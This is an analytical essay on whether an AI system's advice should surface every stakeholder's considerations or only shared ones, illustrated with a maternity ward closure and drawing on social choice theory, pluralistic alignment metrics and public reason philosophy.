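# Whether an AI should surface every stakeholder's considerations or only the shared ones

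## What it means for an AI to cover the considerations that matter

An AI system that advises on a decision affecting many people must choose which considerations to mention. Anyone who builds or tests such a system therefore needs a list of what a good answer should contain. Two simple rules for making this list are opposite extremes. The union rule includes everything that any reasonable stakeholder finds decisive, so the list may grow without limit. The intersection rule includes only what all reasonable stakeholders accept, which may leave out whatever matters to a minority.

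Suppose a health board asks an AI system whether to close a rural maternity ward and send its patients to a larger hospital some distance away. Parents, midwives, paramedics, the board's finance officer and speakers of a minority language each say what they find decisive. All of them name travel time and the safety of a ward that handles few births. The parents, the paramedics and the minority-language speakers also name winter road closures. The midwives add their jobs, the finance officer adds cost, and the minority-language speakers add that the larger hospital has no interpreter.

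| Consideration | Who names it | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time | all five | 5 |
| Safety | all five | 5 |
| Winter road closures | parents, paramedics, minority-language speakers | 3 |
| Jobs | midwives | 1 |
| Cost | finance officer | 1 |
| No interpreter at the other hospital | minority-language speakers | 1 |

The union of the five stakeholders' considerations has six items, and the intersection has two, travel time and safety. A list of the considerations named by at least three stakeholders adds road closures, for a total of three. Only the union includes the interpreter and cost, and no health board could decide the matter without looking at cost.

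If a local heritage group joins and names only the history of the building, the union grows to seven considerations and the intersection becomes empty. The intersection loses travel time and safety, although five of the six stakeholders still name both.

The case is invented, but it closely resembles a real one. In 2018 Dr Gray's Hospital in Moray, in the north of Scotland, went from a consultant-led maternity unit to a community one. Mothers told the reviewers for the Scottish Government's *Moray Maternity Services Review* about travelling 65 miles to Aberdeen in labour, on a single-carriageway road that winter weather can close. The reviewers themselves raised staffing, because the north of Scotland had too few trainee doctors to support a standard consultant-led unit there, and taking trainees from Aberdeen or Inverness would put those hospitals' services at risk. They also heard concerns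 that someone drafting a list in an office would probably miss. One woman said that friends had discussed timing their pregnancies for the summer, and another kept hearing of military families who refused postings to the area.

In 1997 a commission in Ontario proposed closing Montfort, the only hospital in the province whose working language was French. After protests, it ordered deep cuts to the hospital's services instead. In *Lalonde v. Ontario* (2001), the Court of Appeal for Ontario upheld a ruling that quashed the cuts. One reason was that the commission had considered bilingual services but treated the importance of a francophone institution to the French-speaking minority as beyond its mandate. Listing the consideration only as "language services" would have hidden that importance too.

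### Considerations and stakeholders

A *consideration* is a fact, risk, value or interest that bears on a decision. It is *decisive* for someone if they say it could by itself change what should be done. For example, if a finance officer wants cost mentioned but would never let cost alone settle the matter, cost is not decisive for them.

The counts depend on how broadly each consideration is defined, which the definition leaves open. An advisory group that looked at the same Scottish hospital wrote, in the Scottish Government's *Maternity and paediatric services at Dr Gray's Hospital*, that concern about long journeys in bad weather "must be considered as part of the overall safety picture". If road closures therefore belong under safety, the union in the invented case has five items instead of six, and the three-of-five list becomes identical to the intersection. Splitting an item makes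 the union longer and can shrink the intersection. If the paramedics mean the safety of a woman in an ambulance, and everyone else means the safety of a small ward, travel time is the only consideration they all share.

Safety may therefore be on the shared list partly because the word is vague. LaCroix (2026) argues more generally, in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, that values that hold for everybody have to be as abstract as justice, fairness or welfare, which makes them too coarse to determine what an AI system should do.

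A *stakeholder* is a person or group that the decision affects, or that has a recognised say in it. LaCroix uses the word more narrowly, for those an AI system affects, and calls the people who build, deploy, use or profit from it "shareholders". The distinction is useful here because the people who drive through the snow are not the board members who type the question.

It is harder to say who counts as a stakeholder. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) tests definitions on awkward cases, such as the owner of a for-profit prison. The paper argues for excluding people with a purely financial interest and including those with legitimate influence. It adopts a scheme by Mitchell and colleagues in which a stakeholder has at least one of three attributes: legitimacy (roughly, someone owes them a moral or contractual obligation), power, or urgency. A heritage group with some influence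 at the town hall would therefore qualify, and including it would leave no considerations that all the stakeholders share. The scheme also ranks stakeholders by how many of these attributes they have, which a simple head count ignores.

A *reasonable stakeholder* is one whose objections count under some stated test of good faith, evidence or willingness to cooperate. Philosophers disagree about the test. The choice matters because a board that wanted its two shared items back could get them by ruling the heritage group unreasonable. That would be a poor use of the word, since the group's narrow interest is not evidence of bad faith.

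The *union target* includes every consideration that at least one reasonable stakeholder finds decisive. The *intersection target* includes only the considerations that every stakeholder accepts. A *threshold rule* includes a consideration when at least *k* of *n* stakeholders accept it, so *k* = 1 gives the union and *k* = *n* gives the intersection. The three-item list for the ward uses *k* = 3 and *n* = 5.

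### Overton pluralism

In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human intentions and values, *Overton pluralism* is the aim that an AI's answer should contain the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) adapted the term from political science, where the Overton window is the spectrum of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.

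"A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" calls an answer *correct* if it can be conclusively verified or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is *reasonable* if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Developers may add further restrictions, for example for safety. The window *W(x)* is the set of all reasonable answers to a question *x*, and a model is Overton-pluralistic if its output for *x* is *W(x)*.

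The "or" in the definition of a reasonable answer matters to the minority-language speakers because they are too few to be a significant swath of the district. Their objection could therefore fall outside the window unless it qualifies on the evidence. One phone call can establish whether the other hospital has an interpreter, but not how much the lack of one should count. Overton pluralism is thus less inclusive than the union. For any answer that rests on the number of its supporters, it works as a threshold rule with *k* well above 1.

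An "answer" in this scheme is also broader than a consideration. A system could cover the main positions by reporting that some people want the ward closed and others want it open, without mentioning interpreters. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) instead break people's free-form responses into small, non-overlapping claims and check how many of them a model's output covers.

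Ordinary chatbots may already cover some of the considerations that matter. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) relays an argument that Overton pluralism is compatible with the usual training methods, because long conversational answers tend to include a few varied perspectives. But a few perspectives can easily fail to cover the whole Overton window, and Sorensen and colleagues themselves asked for studies of how pluralistic current models are.

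### Naming an item and accepting it

Sorensen and colleagues suggest finding the window by surveying a population for answers, grouping similar ones, and then polling people on which are reasonable, keeping those that reach a minimum level of support. The survey measures *nomination*, which is naming a consideration unprompted, and the poll measures *acceptance*, which is agreeing that a consideration matters once someone else has named it. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected both in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* by having participants write their own view and then vote on other people's statements.

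The maternity ward counts so far include only nominations. Suppose the board now read out all six items and asked each of the five stakeholders whether each one matters. The midwives did not mention the interpreter, perhaps because they didn't think of it, but they may well agree that a woman in labour needs to understand her doctor. If everyone agreed, the interpreter would be on the intersection target despite having only one nomination. The heritage group might likewise accept that safety matters, though it came to talk about the building. An empty intersection can therefore mean either that the stakeholders disagree or that nobody asked them about the items they didn't nominate.

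How the board words that question also affects how many items stakeholders accept. Most items would pass if the board asked "Does this bear on the decision?", but the shared list might stay at two if it asked "Could this alone change the decision?", which is much harder to say yes to. A report that four out of five stakeholders accept an item means little unless it includes the question they were asked.

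This distinction also limits what follows from LaCroix's claim that as more people's values count, the intersection of their preferences rapidly shrinks until it is effectively empty. Adding a person can never enlarge an intersection, but how fast it shrinks depends on the people involved. The argument that it shrinks rapidly is that people value conflicting things, with no measurement of how fast agreement declines. The claim is also about preferences, and people with conflicting preferences can still share considerations. A parent who wants the ward open and a finance officer who wants it closed may both accept that road closures bear on the choice. Shared considerations ought to survive the addition of new stakeholders better than shared preferences do, provided that somebody asks stakeholders which considerations they accept.

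### Coverage and validity

Once there is a target list, a tester can mark an AI's answer against it. Often the tester turns the list into a *rubric*, a list of criteria written by people, with lines such as "mentions that the other hospital has no interpreter". Two numbers then describe the result. *Coverage* is the share of the target list that the answer contains, and *validity* is the share of the answer's considerations that are on the target list. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the formulas for viewpoints, and they carry over to considerations unchanged. With *T* for the target list and *A* for the set of considerations in the answer,

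$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|A \cap T|}{|T|}, \qquad \text{Validity} = \frac{|A \cap T|}{|A|}.$$

Three possible answers to the health board illustrate recall and precision, two measures from information retrieval. The first lists only travel time and safety, so its recall is low. The second lists all six items from the original five stakeholders. The third lists all six plus fourteen more that no stakeholder finds decisive, so its precision is low.

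| Answer | Coverage of union | Validity against union | Coverage of intersection | Validity against intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two shared items | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All six items | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| All six and fourteen others | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Measured against the union target, the short answer has perfect validity but omits two thirds of the list, including the interpreter. The padded answer has perfect coverage, but the board would have to pick the six items out of twenty. Wu and Bodhwani insist on reporting validity and coverage together because a system can look more pluralistic simply by generating more views, supported or not. The choice of target matters just as much, since the six-item answer is perfect under the union rule but two thirds surplus under the intersection rule.

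The coverage and validity formulas need a target set with at least one consideration in it. Once the heritage group is included, no consideration is shared by every stakeholder, so coverage is zero divided by zero and validity is zero for any answer that mentions a consideration.

A tester also has to decide when two phrasings describe the same item. "Icy roads", "snow on the pass" and "winter closures" would earn an answer triple credit if counted separately, so Wu and Bodhwani ask for duplicates to be removed before counting. Coverage also treats every omission alike. Omitting the interpreter takes one sixth off the union score, and so does omitting travel time. It helps to separately score the items that only one group names, because an average over many questions would not show that a system regularly omits them.

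### Collecting, showing and deciding

Disputes about the two rules often confuse three questions that can have different answers: what to collect, what to show the user, and what should govern the decision. The board's staff could gather all six items, have the AI present four, and leave the board to decide on safety alone. People who object that the union would let a heritage group dictate the future of a maternity ward are worried about the decision, while those who call a list of forty items useless are criticizing the display. Neither objection is about what to collect, so neither is a reason to avoid asking the heritage group.

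Mistakes in collecting are the hardest to repair. Wu and Bodhwani observe that no later weighting can recover a perspective that is absent from the material a system works with, and that people cannot choose an option they were never shown. If the interpreter never enters the collection, no choice of threshold will bring it back, whereas a trivial item is easy to delete. Collecting widely therefore guards against omissions with little extra effort, even for someone who favours a short final list.

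*On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026), which concerns decisions in healthcare operations, gathers several reasons to doubt the shortcut of having AI models play the stakeholders. In simulated political debates, models assigned a persona drift back towards their own default positions, and groups of models converge more strongly than groups of people do. Both tendencies would make the list of shared considerations look longer than it is, and items like the interpreter would be lost.

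An AI *surfaces* a consideration when it states it for the user to weigh, without endorsing it. An answer can surface the building's history without treating it as equal to a mother's safety, though a bare list can suggest that the two are equal. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a badly drawn window risks false balance, and suggest giving the support or certainty for each answer next to its content, which language models did poorly in 2024. Such a note about the interpreter might read "raised by one group of five; the hospital confirms it has none".

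A survey can't settle what should govern the decision, because that is a moral and political question. Wu and Bodhwani separate learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs. They point out that a tool for deliberation may deliberately raise neglected arguments, while a tool for estimating public opinion should not. In the Montfort case, the lower court sent the restructuring back for reconsideration and did not design a hospital system itself. Still, the Court of Appeal for Ontario required the commission to give serious weight to the hospital's importance to the French-speaking minority, not just mention that minority.

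### How little has been written on the question

Hardly anyone has asked directly whether the list of expected considerations should be a union or an intersection. LaCroix's remark about shrinking intersections comes close, but it concerns whose values an AI system should serve. Wu and Bodhwani's survey gives some idea of how thin the nearest literature is. Of the 70 works they collected on pluralistic alignment and related subjects, 29 tied a stated aim to an identifiable human population. They sorted these 29 by aim, counting a work once for each aim it pursued, which gave 38 entries. Of these, 4 concern Overton pluralism, 16 concern models that adopt a given perspective on request, as if the board asked for only the paramedics' view, and 18 concern models that give each answer as often as a population would.

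The four include the tests by Poole-Dayan and colleagues and by Mundada and colleagues, and the training method in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026). None of them compares the range of views between countries or between groups within a population. So nobody in that corpus has measured which perspectives have support across groups and which have it mainly within one, which is nearly the difference between the intersection and the union. Wu and Bodhwani caution that their counts describe the works they collected, not the whole field. Even so, most of the relevant evidence has to come from people working on other questions: theorists of collective choice, philosophers who disagree about which reasons may justify a public decision, researchers who count what different groups list, courts and doctors who decide what patients must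 be told, and companies that write rules for their own chatbots.

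## Formal analysis of the two rules and the rules between them

Both rules already have names in collective choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's judgements into one. Chen and Endriss (2017), in *Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, consider a group of *n* members who disagree about which arguments in a debate attack which others. Under a *quota rule*, the group accepts an attack when at least *q* members support it. They call the rule with *q* = 1 the nomination rule and the rule with *q* = *n* the unanimity rule. Applied to considerations instead of attacks, these rules are the union and the intersection, and the other quotas are the threshold rules between them.

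Quota rules are the only rules that meet Chen and Endriss's six conditions. They treat all members alike (anonymity) and all items alike (neutrality). They judge each item only by who supports it (independence), and extra support never removes an item (monotonicity). They accept whatever everyone supports (unanimity) and nothing that nobody supports (groundedness). According to *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014), any rule that meets the first four conditions must use a threshold, but that threshold could be zero, which accepts every item, or *n* + 1, which accepts none.

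Anyone who rejects every threshold must therefore give up one of these conditions. A rule that favours grave items over trivial ones violates neutrality. A rule that divides limited space among groups violates independence, because whether an item is included depends on which items already are. The result also assumes that all members judge the same set of items. This assumption fits acceptance, where the health board reads out every item, better than nomination.

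### How the lists change as people join

A newcomer can add items to the union but can't remove any, because each existing item is still on someone else's list. In the intersection, the newcomer removes every item missing from their own list and can't add any, because an item that was already excluded is still missing from someone else's list.

A threshold rule with a fixed *k* behaves like the union in this respect. If the threshold is a share of the group, the list can grow or shrink when a stakeholder joins. In the ward case, three of the five stakeholders name road closures, which just meets a 60% threshold. When the heritage group joins, the share falls to three of six, or 50%, and the rule drops road closures even though nobody has changed their mind.

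To see how fast the lists change, suppose that each of *n* people names an item independently with probability *p*. Then

$$P(\text{in the union}) = 1-(1-p)^n, \qquad P(\text{in the intersection}) = p^n.$$

With 20 people, an item that one person in ten would name enters the union 88% of the time. An item that nine in ten would name survives the intersection only 12% of the time. The thresholds in between follow from the binomial distribution:

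| Threshold (*n* = 20) | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (union) | 0.88 | >0.99 | >0.99 |
| 3 | 0.32 | >0.99 | >0.99 |
| 10 | <0.01 | 0.59 | >0.99 |
| 18 | <0.01 | <0.01 | 0.68 |
| 20 (intersection) | <0.01 | <0.01 | 0.12 |

Most of what the intersection loses is rejected by only one or two stakeholders. Allowing one refusal raises the popular item's survival rate from 12% to 39%, and allowing two raises it to 68%.

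Real people's lists are not independent, since colleagues and neighbours tend to name the same things. Suppose the 20 people form four blocs of five, and everyone in a bloc copies the same list. Then *n* is in effect 4, the unpopular item enters the union only 34% of the time, and the popular one appears in the intersection 66% of the time. Positive correlation makes both rules less extreme, and if all 20 lists are identical, the union and the intersection are the same. Correlation can also be negative. Speakers at a public meeting often skip what earlier speakers have said, so a clerk who counted mentions might find an empty intersection even when the speakers agree.

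Whether anyone names the interpreter depends more on who is in the sample than on how large it is. Suppose minority-language speakers always name the interpreter, nobody else does, and they make up 2% of the district. A random sample of 20 residents would include at least one of them only 33% of the time, and a random sample of 120 would still have a 9% chance of including none. Deliberately inviting one minority-language speaker would ensure that the interpreter is named.

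### Whether the union levels off

Adding up the union probabilities of all the items gives the expected length of the union:

$$U(n) = \sum_j \left[1-(1-p_j)^n\right].$$

If there are only *M* items that anyone would ever name, this sum approaches *M*. If there are infinitely many items that hardly anyone names, it can keep rising.

The standard model of a list that keeps rising comes from linguistics. Heaps' law, as *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) states it, relates the number of distinct words *V* in a text to the number of words *N* read so far:

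$$V(N) \approx C N^{\eta}, \qquad 0 < \eta < 1.$$

*C* is a positive constant. With nominations in place of words, an exponent of 0.5 means that quadrupling the number of nominations doubles the number of distinct considerations. If everyone names about the same number of considerations, the same exponent applies to the number of people. The two kinds of curve are hard to tell apart at first. In the table below, both start at 16 considerations for five people.

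| People | 40 possible items, each with *p* = 0.1 | Power curve with exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 16 |
| 20 | 35 | 33 |
| 50 | 40 | 52 |
| 200 | 40 | 104 |

A tester who stopped at 20 people could not tell which curve the list followed, and would be badly wrong about 200 people if they guessed.

There is some reason to expect the power curve. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws* (2018) shows that random sampling produces Heaps' law if the frequency of the item at rank *R* is proportional to *R* to the power −α. *Zipf's Law Leads to Heaps' Law* (2010) reports that the exponent is 1/α when α is above 1, so α = 2 gives the curve in the table and a flatter ranking with α = 1.25 gives an exponent of 0.8. Considerations could plausibly follow such a ranking, with a few that everyone names and many that almost nobody names.

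But the analogy is loose. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws* notes that observed rankings are far from pure power laws. Vocabulary growth also slows further in very long texts. Finding out which curve applies to considerations requires counting the ones real people list.

### Estimating what is still missing

A board that has heard five stakeholders would like to know whether a sixth is worth hearing. The *Good-Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, can help with this question. It estimates the chance that the next observation is new by dividing the number of items seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If many items have turned up only once, there are probably others that have not turned up yet. In the ward case, three items (jobs, cost and the interpreter) have one nomination each, out of 16 nominations, so the estimate is 3/16, or about 0.19.

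Good assumed that each observation belongs to a single species. Each stakeholder names several items and never names the same one twice, so 0.19 is only a rough estimate. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) covers observations that each have several features. Its estimate of how many new items the next person will name is the number of items named by only one person divided by the number of people, which is 3/5, or 0.6.

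Leaving out each stakeholder in turn and checking whether the union of considerations shrinks gives the same figure. It shrinks in three of the five cases. Leaving out the midwives removes jobs, leaving out the finance officer removes cost, and leaving out the minority-language speakers removes the interpreter. Leaving out the parents or the paramedics removes nothing.

Five people are too few for much confidence. Ayed and colleagues give an upper bound on the mean squared error. For five people who name an average of 3.2 items each, the bound allows a typical error of about 1.3 items, which is twice the estimate. For a hundred such people, it allows an error of about 0.25 items.

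The estimate also assumes that the next person comes from the same population as the others. The heritage group did bring one new item, but it joined without being invited.

Still, the estimate gives the union a stopping rule, which it otherwise lacks. Ayed and colleagues propose that geneticists keep sequencing genomes until the estimate falls below a chosen level. A board could likewise stop once it expected less than one new item from ten more interviews. It would be assuming that the missing items are no more serious than the ones it has, because the estimate doesn't measure seriousness.

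### Splitting and merging items

Dividing the concerns into items differently changes these estimates, as well as the union and the intersection. The table below counts the same five stakeholders' concerns under four ways of dividing them.

| How the items are drawn | Union | Intersection | Nominations | Items named once | Chance the next nomination is new | New items from the next person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
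| The original six | 6 | 2 | 16 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| Road closures merged into safety | 5 | 2 | 13 | 3 | 0.23 | 0.6 |
| Safety split into ambulance and ward | 7 | 1 | 16 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| Roads, jobs and cost merged as "practical effects" | 4 | 3 | 16 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.2 |

In the last row, three items are merged into "practical effects," which appears on all five lists and so joins the intersection, even though no stakeholder named more than one of the three. The merger also makes the search for missing items look nearly complete, because it absorbs two of the three items that only one stakeholder named. This is a problem for anyone who reports a count of shared considerations, since whoever draws up the items can create or remove consensus by changing how precisely they are worded.

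One workable test is whether the same remedy would deal with both concerns. Hiring an interpreter does nothing about the snow, so the language barrier and the snow are two items. A plough would deal with both "icy roads" and "winter closures", so those are one item. The test won't settle every case. Its main advantage is that a tester can apply it before seeing the counts.

### Gaming the rules

People who know the rule can exploit it. Under the union, a group can flood the list with considerations. This doesn't harm the collection itself, but nobody reads a list of thousands, so someone has to choose what each reader sees.

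*Rules Before Oracles* (Syed, Zanker and Silaghi, 2026) simulates this problem for a poll in which people see a limited number of arguments before they vote. It measures the share of the reasons in play at that moment that appear among the displayed arguments. When a coalition submitted many arguments that all gave the same reason, this share fell from 0.81 to 0.34. With a weighting that adjusted for the number of authors, it was 0.44. A control run with the same volume of arguments showed that about four fifths of the drop occurred because the coalition's arguments all gave the same reason. Without an attack, the share was only about 0.03 below the best any selection method could achieve.

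The agents were simulated and debated only two propositions, so the sizes of these drops may not carry over to real polls. The direction is believable, though, and strengthens the case for removing duplicates before counting. Removing duplicates does not help against a group that submits forty different trivial concerns. The union treats each one as a new item, and the only defence is the requirement that a reasonable stakeholder find it decisive.

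The intersection is easier to sabotage because a single stakeholder can exclude a consideration. Chen and Endriss point out that unanimity is the only quota rule that gives individual members a veto. A finance officer who doesn't want the board to dwell on travel time can exclude it by declining to agree that it matters.

*Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules* (Arribillaga and Bonifacio, 2022) analyses incentives to lie when a group chooses a subset of a fixed set of objects. It starts from a 1991 result by Barberà and colleagues that nobody gains by lying, whatever the quota, if each person divides the objects into good and bad and always prefers a subset with one more good object or one fewer bad one.

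Without that assumption, lying can benefit the liar, and Arribillaga and Bonifacio study when it does so *obviously*. A beneficial lie is obvious if its best possible outcome is better than honesty's best, or if its worst is better than honesty's worst. They prove that no beneficial lie is obvious under quotas from 2 to *n* − 1. That range excludes the union (a quota of 1) and the intersection (a quota of *n*).

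For example, suppose the finance officer would rather the list included neither cost nor jobs, but would hate to see jobs there without cost. Under the union rule, if the officer honestly names neither, the midwives can get jobs listed without cost. If the officer names cost, it will be listed whatever anyone else does, so jobs cannot appear without it. With a threshold of two, the officer's vote alone would not guarantee that cost is listed.

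That suggests requiring a seconder as a simple fix, but this would also drop the interpreter, which has only one nomination, unless the board first reads the item out and asks whether anyone else accepts it. The theorem also assumes a fixed set of objects, so it doesn't protect against people inventing new ones.

### Weighing an item by the cost of leaving it out

A threshold counts supporters and ignores what is at stake. The alternative is to ask what would happen if the answer left the item out. Let *P* be the chance that the omission changes the decision for the worse, *L* the loss if it does, and *c* the harm done because the item takes attention from other items. The answer should surface the item when

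$$P \times L > c.$$

The reasoning comes from decision theory. Horvitz and Barry (2013), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, worked on displays for the NASA Mission Control engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's thrusters. They defined the *expected value of revealed information* as the difference in value between the best action given what is already on the screen and the best action given the extra information as well, with both actions evaluated using all the evidence. This value is zero if the action stays the same, and it equals *P* × *L* in the simplest case, where the omission can do only one kind of harm. A net version subtracts the loss from the time people need to review the addition.

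Limited attention matters even when the adviser cares only about the reader's interests. *Optimal Attention Management* (2020) models a well-meaning sender and a receiver for whom attention takes effort, and shows that the sender sometimes does better by withholding information so that the receiver concentrates on the most relevant issues. The harm from adding an item probably grows with the length of the list, because a fortieth item competes for attention with everything above it, whereas a fourth displaces little. If so, the rule produces a finite list even if the union of stakeholders' considerations is endless.

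Here are some invented figures for a hundred residents near the maternity ward, with an attention cost of 1 for every item:

| Item | Residents who name it | Chance that omission changes the outcome | Loss if it does | Expected loss | Surface? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interpreter | 2 | 0.03 | 400 | 12 | Yes |
| Parking charges | 80 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.2 | No |
| Travel time | 100 | 0.001 | 500 | 0.5 | No |

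Any threshold from 3 to 80 would include parking charges and leave out the interpreter. The expected-loss rule does the opposite, and would still include the interpreter if the chance in the table were ten times too high.

In the last row, travel time fails because the board already knows about it, so leaving it out would hardly ever change the decision. The items that everyone shares may therefore be the least worth repeating to a well-informed reader. *P* is higher for a newly appointed board member. To account for such differences, Horvitz and Barry have a second measure, the expected value of displayed information, which includes a model of what the user believes.

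The rule can go wrong when applied item by item. Suppose road closures and a shortage of ambulances would each be enough to persuade the board to keep the ward. Leaving out either one alone doesn't change the decision, so the rule omits both, and the board closes the ward without having heard of either. Horvitz and Barry avoid this by defining the value for sets of information, which means checking many more combinations.

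Choosing the loss figures is a harder problem. A finance officer and a pregnant woman will assign very different losses to the same event, and an AI system that picks one figure takes a side in the dispute it was supposed to describe. A head count is a cruder measure, but anyone can check it.

### Sharing out a limited space

Suppose now that the answer has room for a fixed number of items, *m*. The simplest method takes the *m* items with the most supporters. Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, describe its weakness in elections: if 51% of voters approve the same *m* candidates, the other 49% may get nobody. They propose a minimum standard, *justified representation*. Write *A*ᵢ for the items that person *i* approves. A slate *W* of *m* items meets the standard if there is no group *G* of at least *n*/*m* people for whom

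$$\bigcap_{i \in G} A_i \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad A_i \cap W = \emptyset \ \text{ for every } i \in G.$$

In words, a group large enough to deserve one of the *m* places, whose members agree on at least one item, must not go entirely unrepresented. (Aziz and colleagues write *k* for the size of the slate, which here already means the threshold.)

Such a slate always exists, and a greedy procedure finds it. The procedure picks the item with the most supporters, sets those supporters aside, and repeats with the people who remain. If a neglected group of *n*/*m* people with a common item were left after *m* picks, every pick would have had at least that many supporters. The *m* picks would then have set aside all *n* people, leaving nobody to form the group.

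A finished slate fails if, for any item, at least *n*/*m* people approve that item but approve nothing on the slate. In the ward case with three places, *n*/*m* is 5/3, so two such people are enough to make a slate fail. All five stakeholders name travel time, so once it is on the slate, everyone has something and the count for every item is zero. A slate of travel time, jobs and cost therefore passes, as does a slate of five items that leaves out only the interpreter.

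Justified representation protects the heritage group, which agrees with nobody, better than the minority-language speakers. With six stakeholders and six places, each stakeholder has a claim to at least one consideration they name. The heritage group names only the building's history, so a slate without it fails. The minority-language speakers also care about the journey, so a slate that includes the journey can pass without the interpreter.

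Aziz and colleagues propose a stronger standard, *extended justified representation*, for large groups that agree on several items. If a group is ℓ times the minimum size and its members all approve the same ℓ items, at least one member must have ℓ approved items on the slate. Of the rules they examine, only Proportional Approval Voting meets this standard. For each person, it gives the first approved item on the slate 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, and it picks the slate with the highest total.

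With five places for the six original ward items, this rule leaves out the interpreter. Jobs would be the midwives' third item and cost would be the finance officer's third, each worth 1/3 of a point. The interpreter would be the minority-language speakers' fourth, worth 1/4. Taking travel time and safety off the ballot first doesn't change this result either. With three places left, the greedy procedure picks road closures, which the minority-language speakers also named, and then jobs and cost.

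But Aziz and colleagues designed these standards for committees, where a single representative can raise any of a voter's concerns. In a list of considerations, a line about travel time doesn't cover the same person's concern about interpreters.

Justified representation may be more useful as a minimum requirement added to another ranking method. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) applies it this way to online comments. The platform considers only sets of comments that meet the requirement and picks the one with the highest total score, for civility, for example. In experiments on comments about campus protests, the requirement improved representation significantly without harming other measures of the conversation's quality. If the score measured expected loss, the interpreter's concern would be included because it is grave, and the requirement would keep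 any sizeable group from being shut out.

### Slates of whole viewpoints

The methods so far choose among items that people have already put forward. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) also has a language model write new statements. It uses two kinds of query. A *discriminative query* predicts how much a given person would like a given statement. A *generative query* takes a group and a number *r*, and returns the statement that maximises the *r*-th highest rating in the group. If *r* is the size of the group, the result is a lowest common denominator, because the query maximises the rating of the least satisfied member. If *r* is 1, the statement may appeal strongly to only one person.

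The procedure sets *r* to about *n*/*m*, asks for a statement, removes the *n*/*m* people who like it best, and repeats with the rest, so it is in effect a threshold rule applied anew each round. Fish and colleagues prove that it achieves *balanced justified representation* if the queries are answered perfectly. This means that each statement represents an equal share of the people, up to rounding, and that there is no group of at least *n*/*m* people who all rate some other statement at or above a certain level and all rate their own assigned statements below it.

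Real queries are imperfect. When Fish and colleagues gave a language model the whole task at once, its statements did not respond enough to *r*, so they split the task. The model rated how far each person agreed with 50 points sampled from summaries of the participants' answers, a clustering method used those ratings to find like-minded groups, and the model then wrote statements for the groups. Queries may also be limited to batches of people. If each batch has somewhat fewer than *n*/*m* people, no procedure can guarantee even ordinary justified representation, because in every batch some niche statement may look as good as the popular one. If people's preferences have some structure, random samples are enough, and their size need not grow with the population.

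In a trial, Fish and colleagues condensed the views of 100 US residents on abortion policy into five statements. They then matched 100 new participants to the statements, 20 to each, to maximise the average rating. Of the new participants, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". A baseline set of statements did nearly as well, with 78 ratings in the top two grades. The ratings measure whether people recognised their position in a statement, not whether the five statements together included everything that anyone found decisive.

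Fish and colleagues chose to have each statement express a whole viewpoint. They considered letting statements express single aspects of a view, with several representing each person, but concluded that this would produce slates of vague, inoffensive statements. In their example, a slate of two statements represents two people. Each person has a specific statement that they rate 3 and the other rates 0, and there are two bland statements that both people rate 2. Extended justified representation rules out the pair of specific statements in favour of blander ones, whereas the balanced standard requires the specific pair.

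That warning applies to a list of considerations, because it is a list of aspects. Writing whole viewpoints instead would help the minority-language speakers in the ward case if the slate had five places for the five stakeholders. Each stakeholder could then insist on a statement that fully expressed their view, and the speakers' statement would include the interpreter. With three places, the speakers would need an ally. In a district where they make up 2% of the people, they could not claim a statement of their own until the slate had fifty places.

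## Philosophical arguments for including every objection or only shared reasons

Political philosophers have long had a similar dispute about laws. People who reason freely reach different conclusions about religion, morality and how to live, but the state's laws bind them all. Theorists of *public reason* think a law is legitimate only if its supporters can justify it to everyone it binds. They disagree about whether the justification has to rest on reasons that everyone shares.

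The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* gives the principle that a coercive law is justified if and only if every member of the public has sufficient reason to endorse it. A reason is sufficient for someone if it has something in its favour and nothing defeats it. The principle is broad enough for both sides because it leaves open whether everyone must have the same reason.

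### Consensus and convergence

On the *consensus view*, only reasons that all reasonable citizens can share may justify a law. The view comes mainly from the American philosopher John Rawls. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) sets a criterion of reciprocity, which requires people who propose terms of cooperation to think it at least reasonable for others to accept those terms as free and equal citizens. He gives the easy case of Michael Servetus, whom John Calvin wanted to burn at the stake. Servetus could understand Calvin's reasons, but nobody could reasonably expect him to accept them. Rawls applied this requirement only to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, but Jonathan Quong, a later defender of the view, extends it to ordinary laws.

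On the *convergence view*, which Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier defend, each person may have a different reason for accepting a law. In *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason*, Vallier (2010) argues that even reasons from a person's religion or philosophy of life can count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a trade. Someone with apples and someone with bananas can each have a good reason to swap without sharing or even knowing the other's reason.

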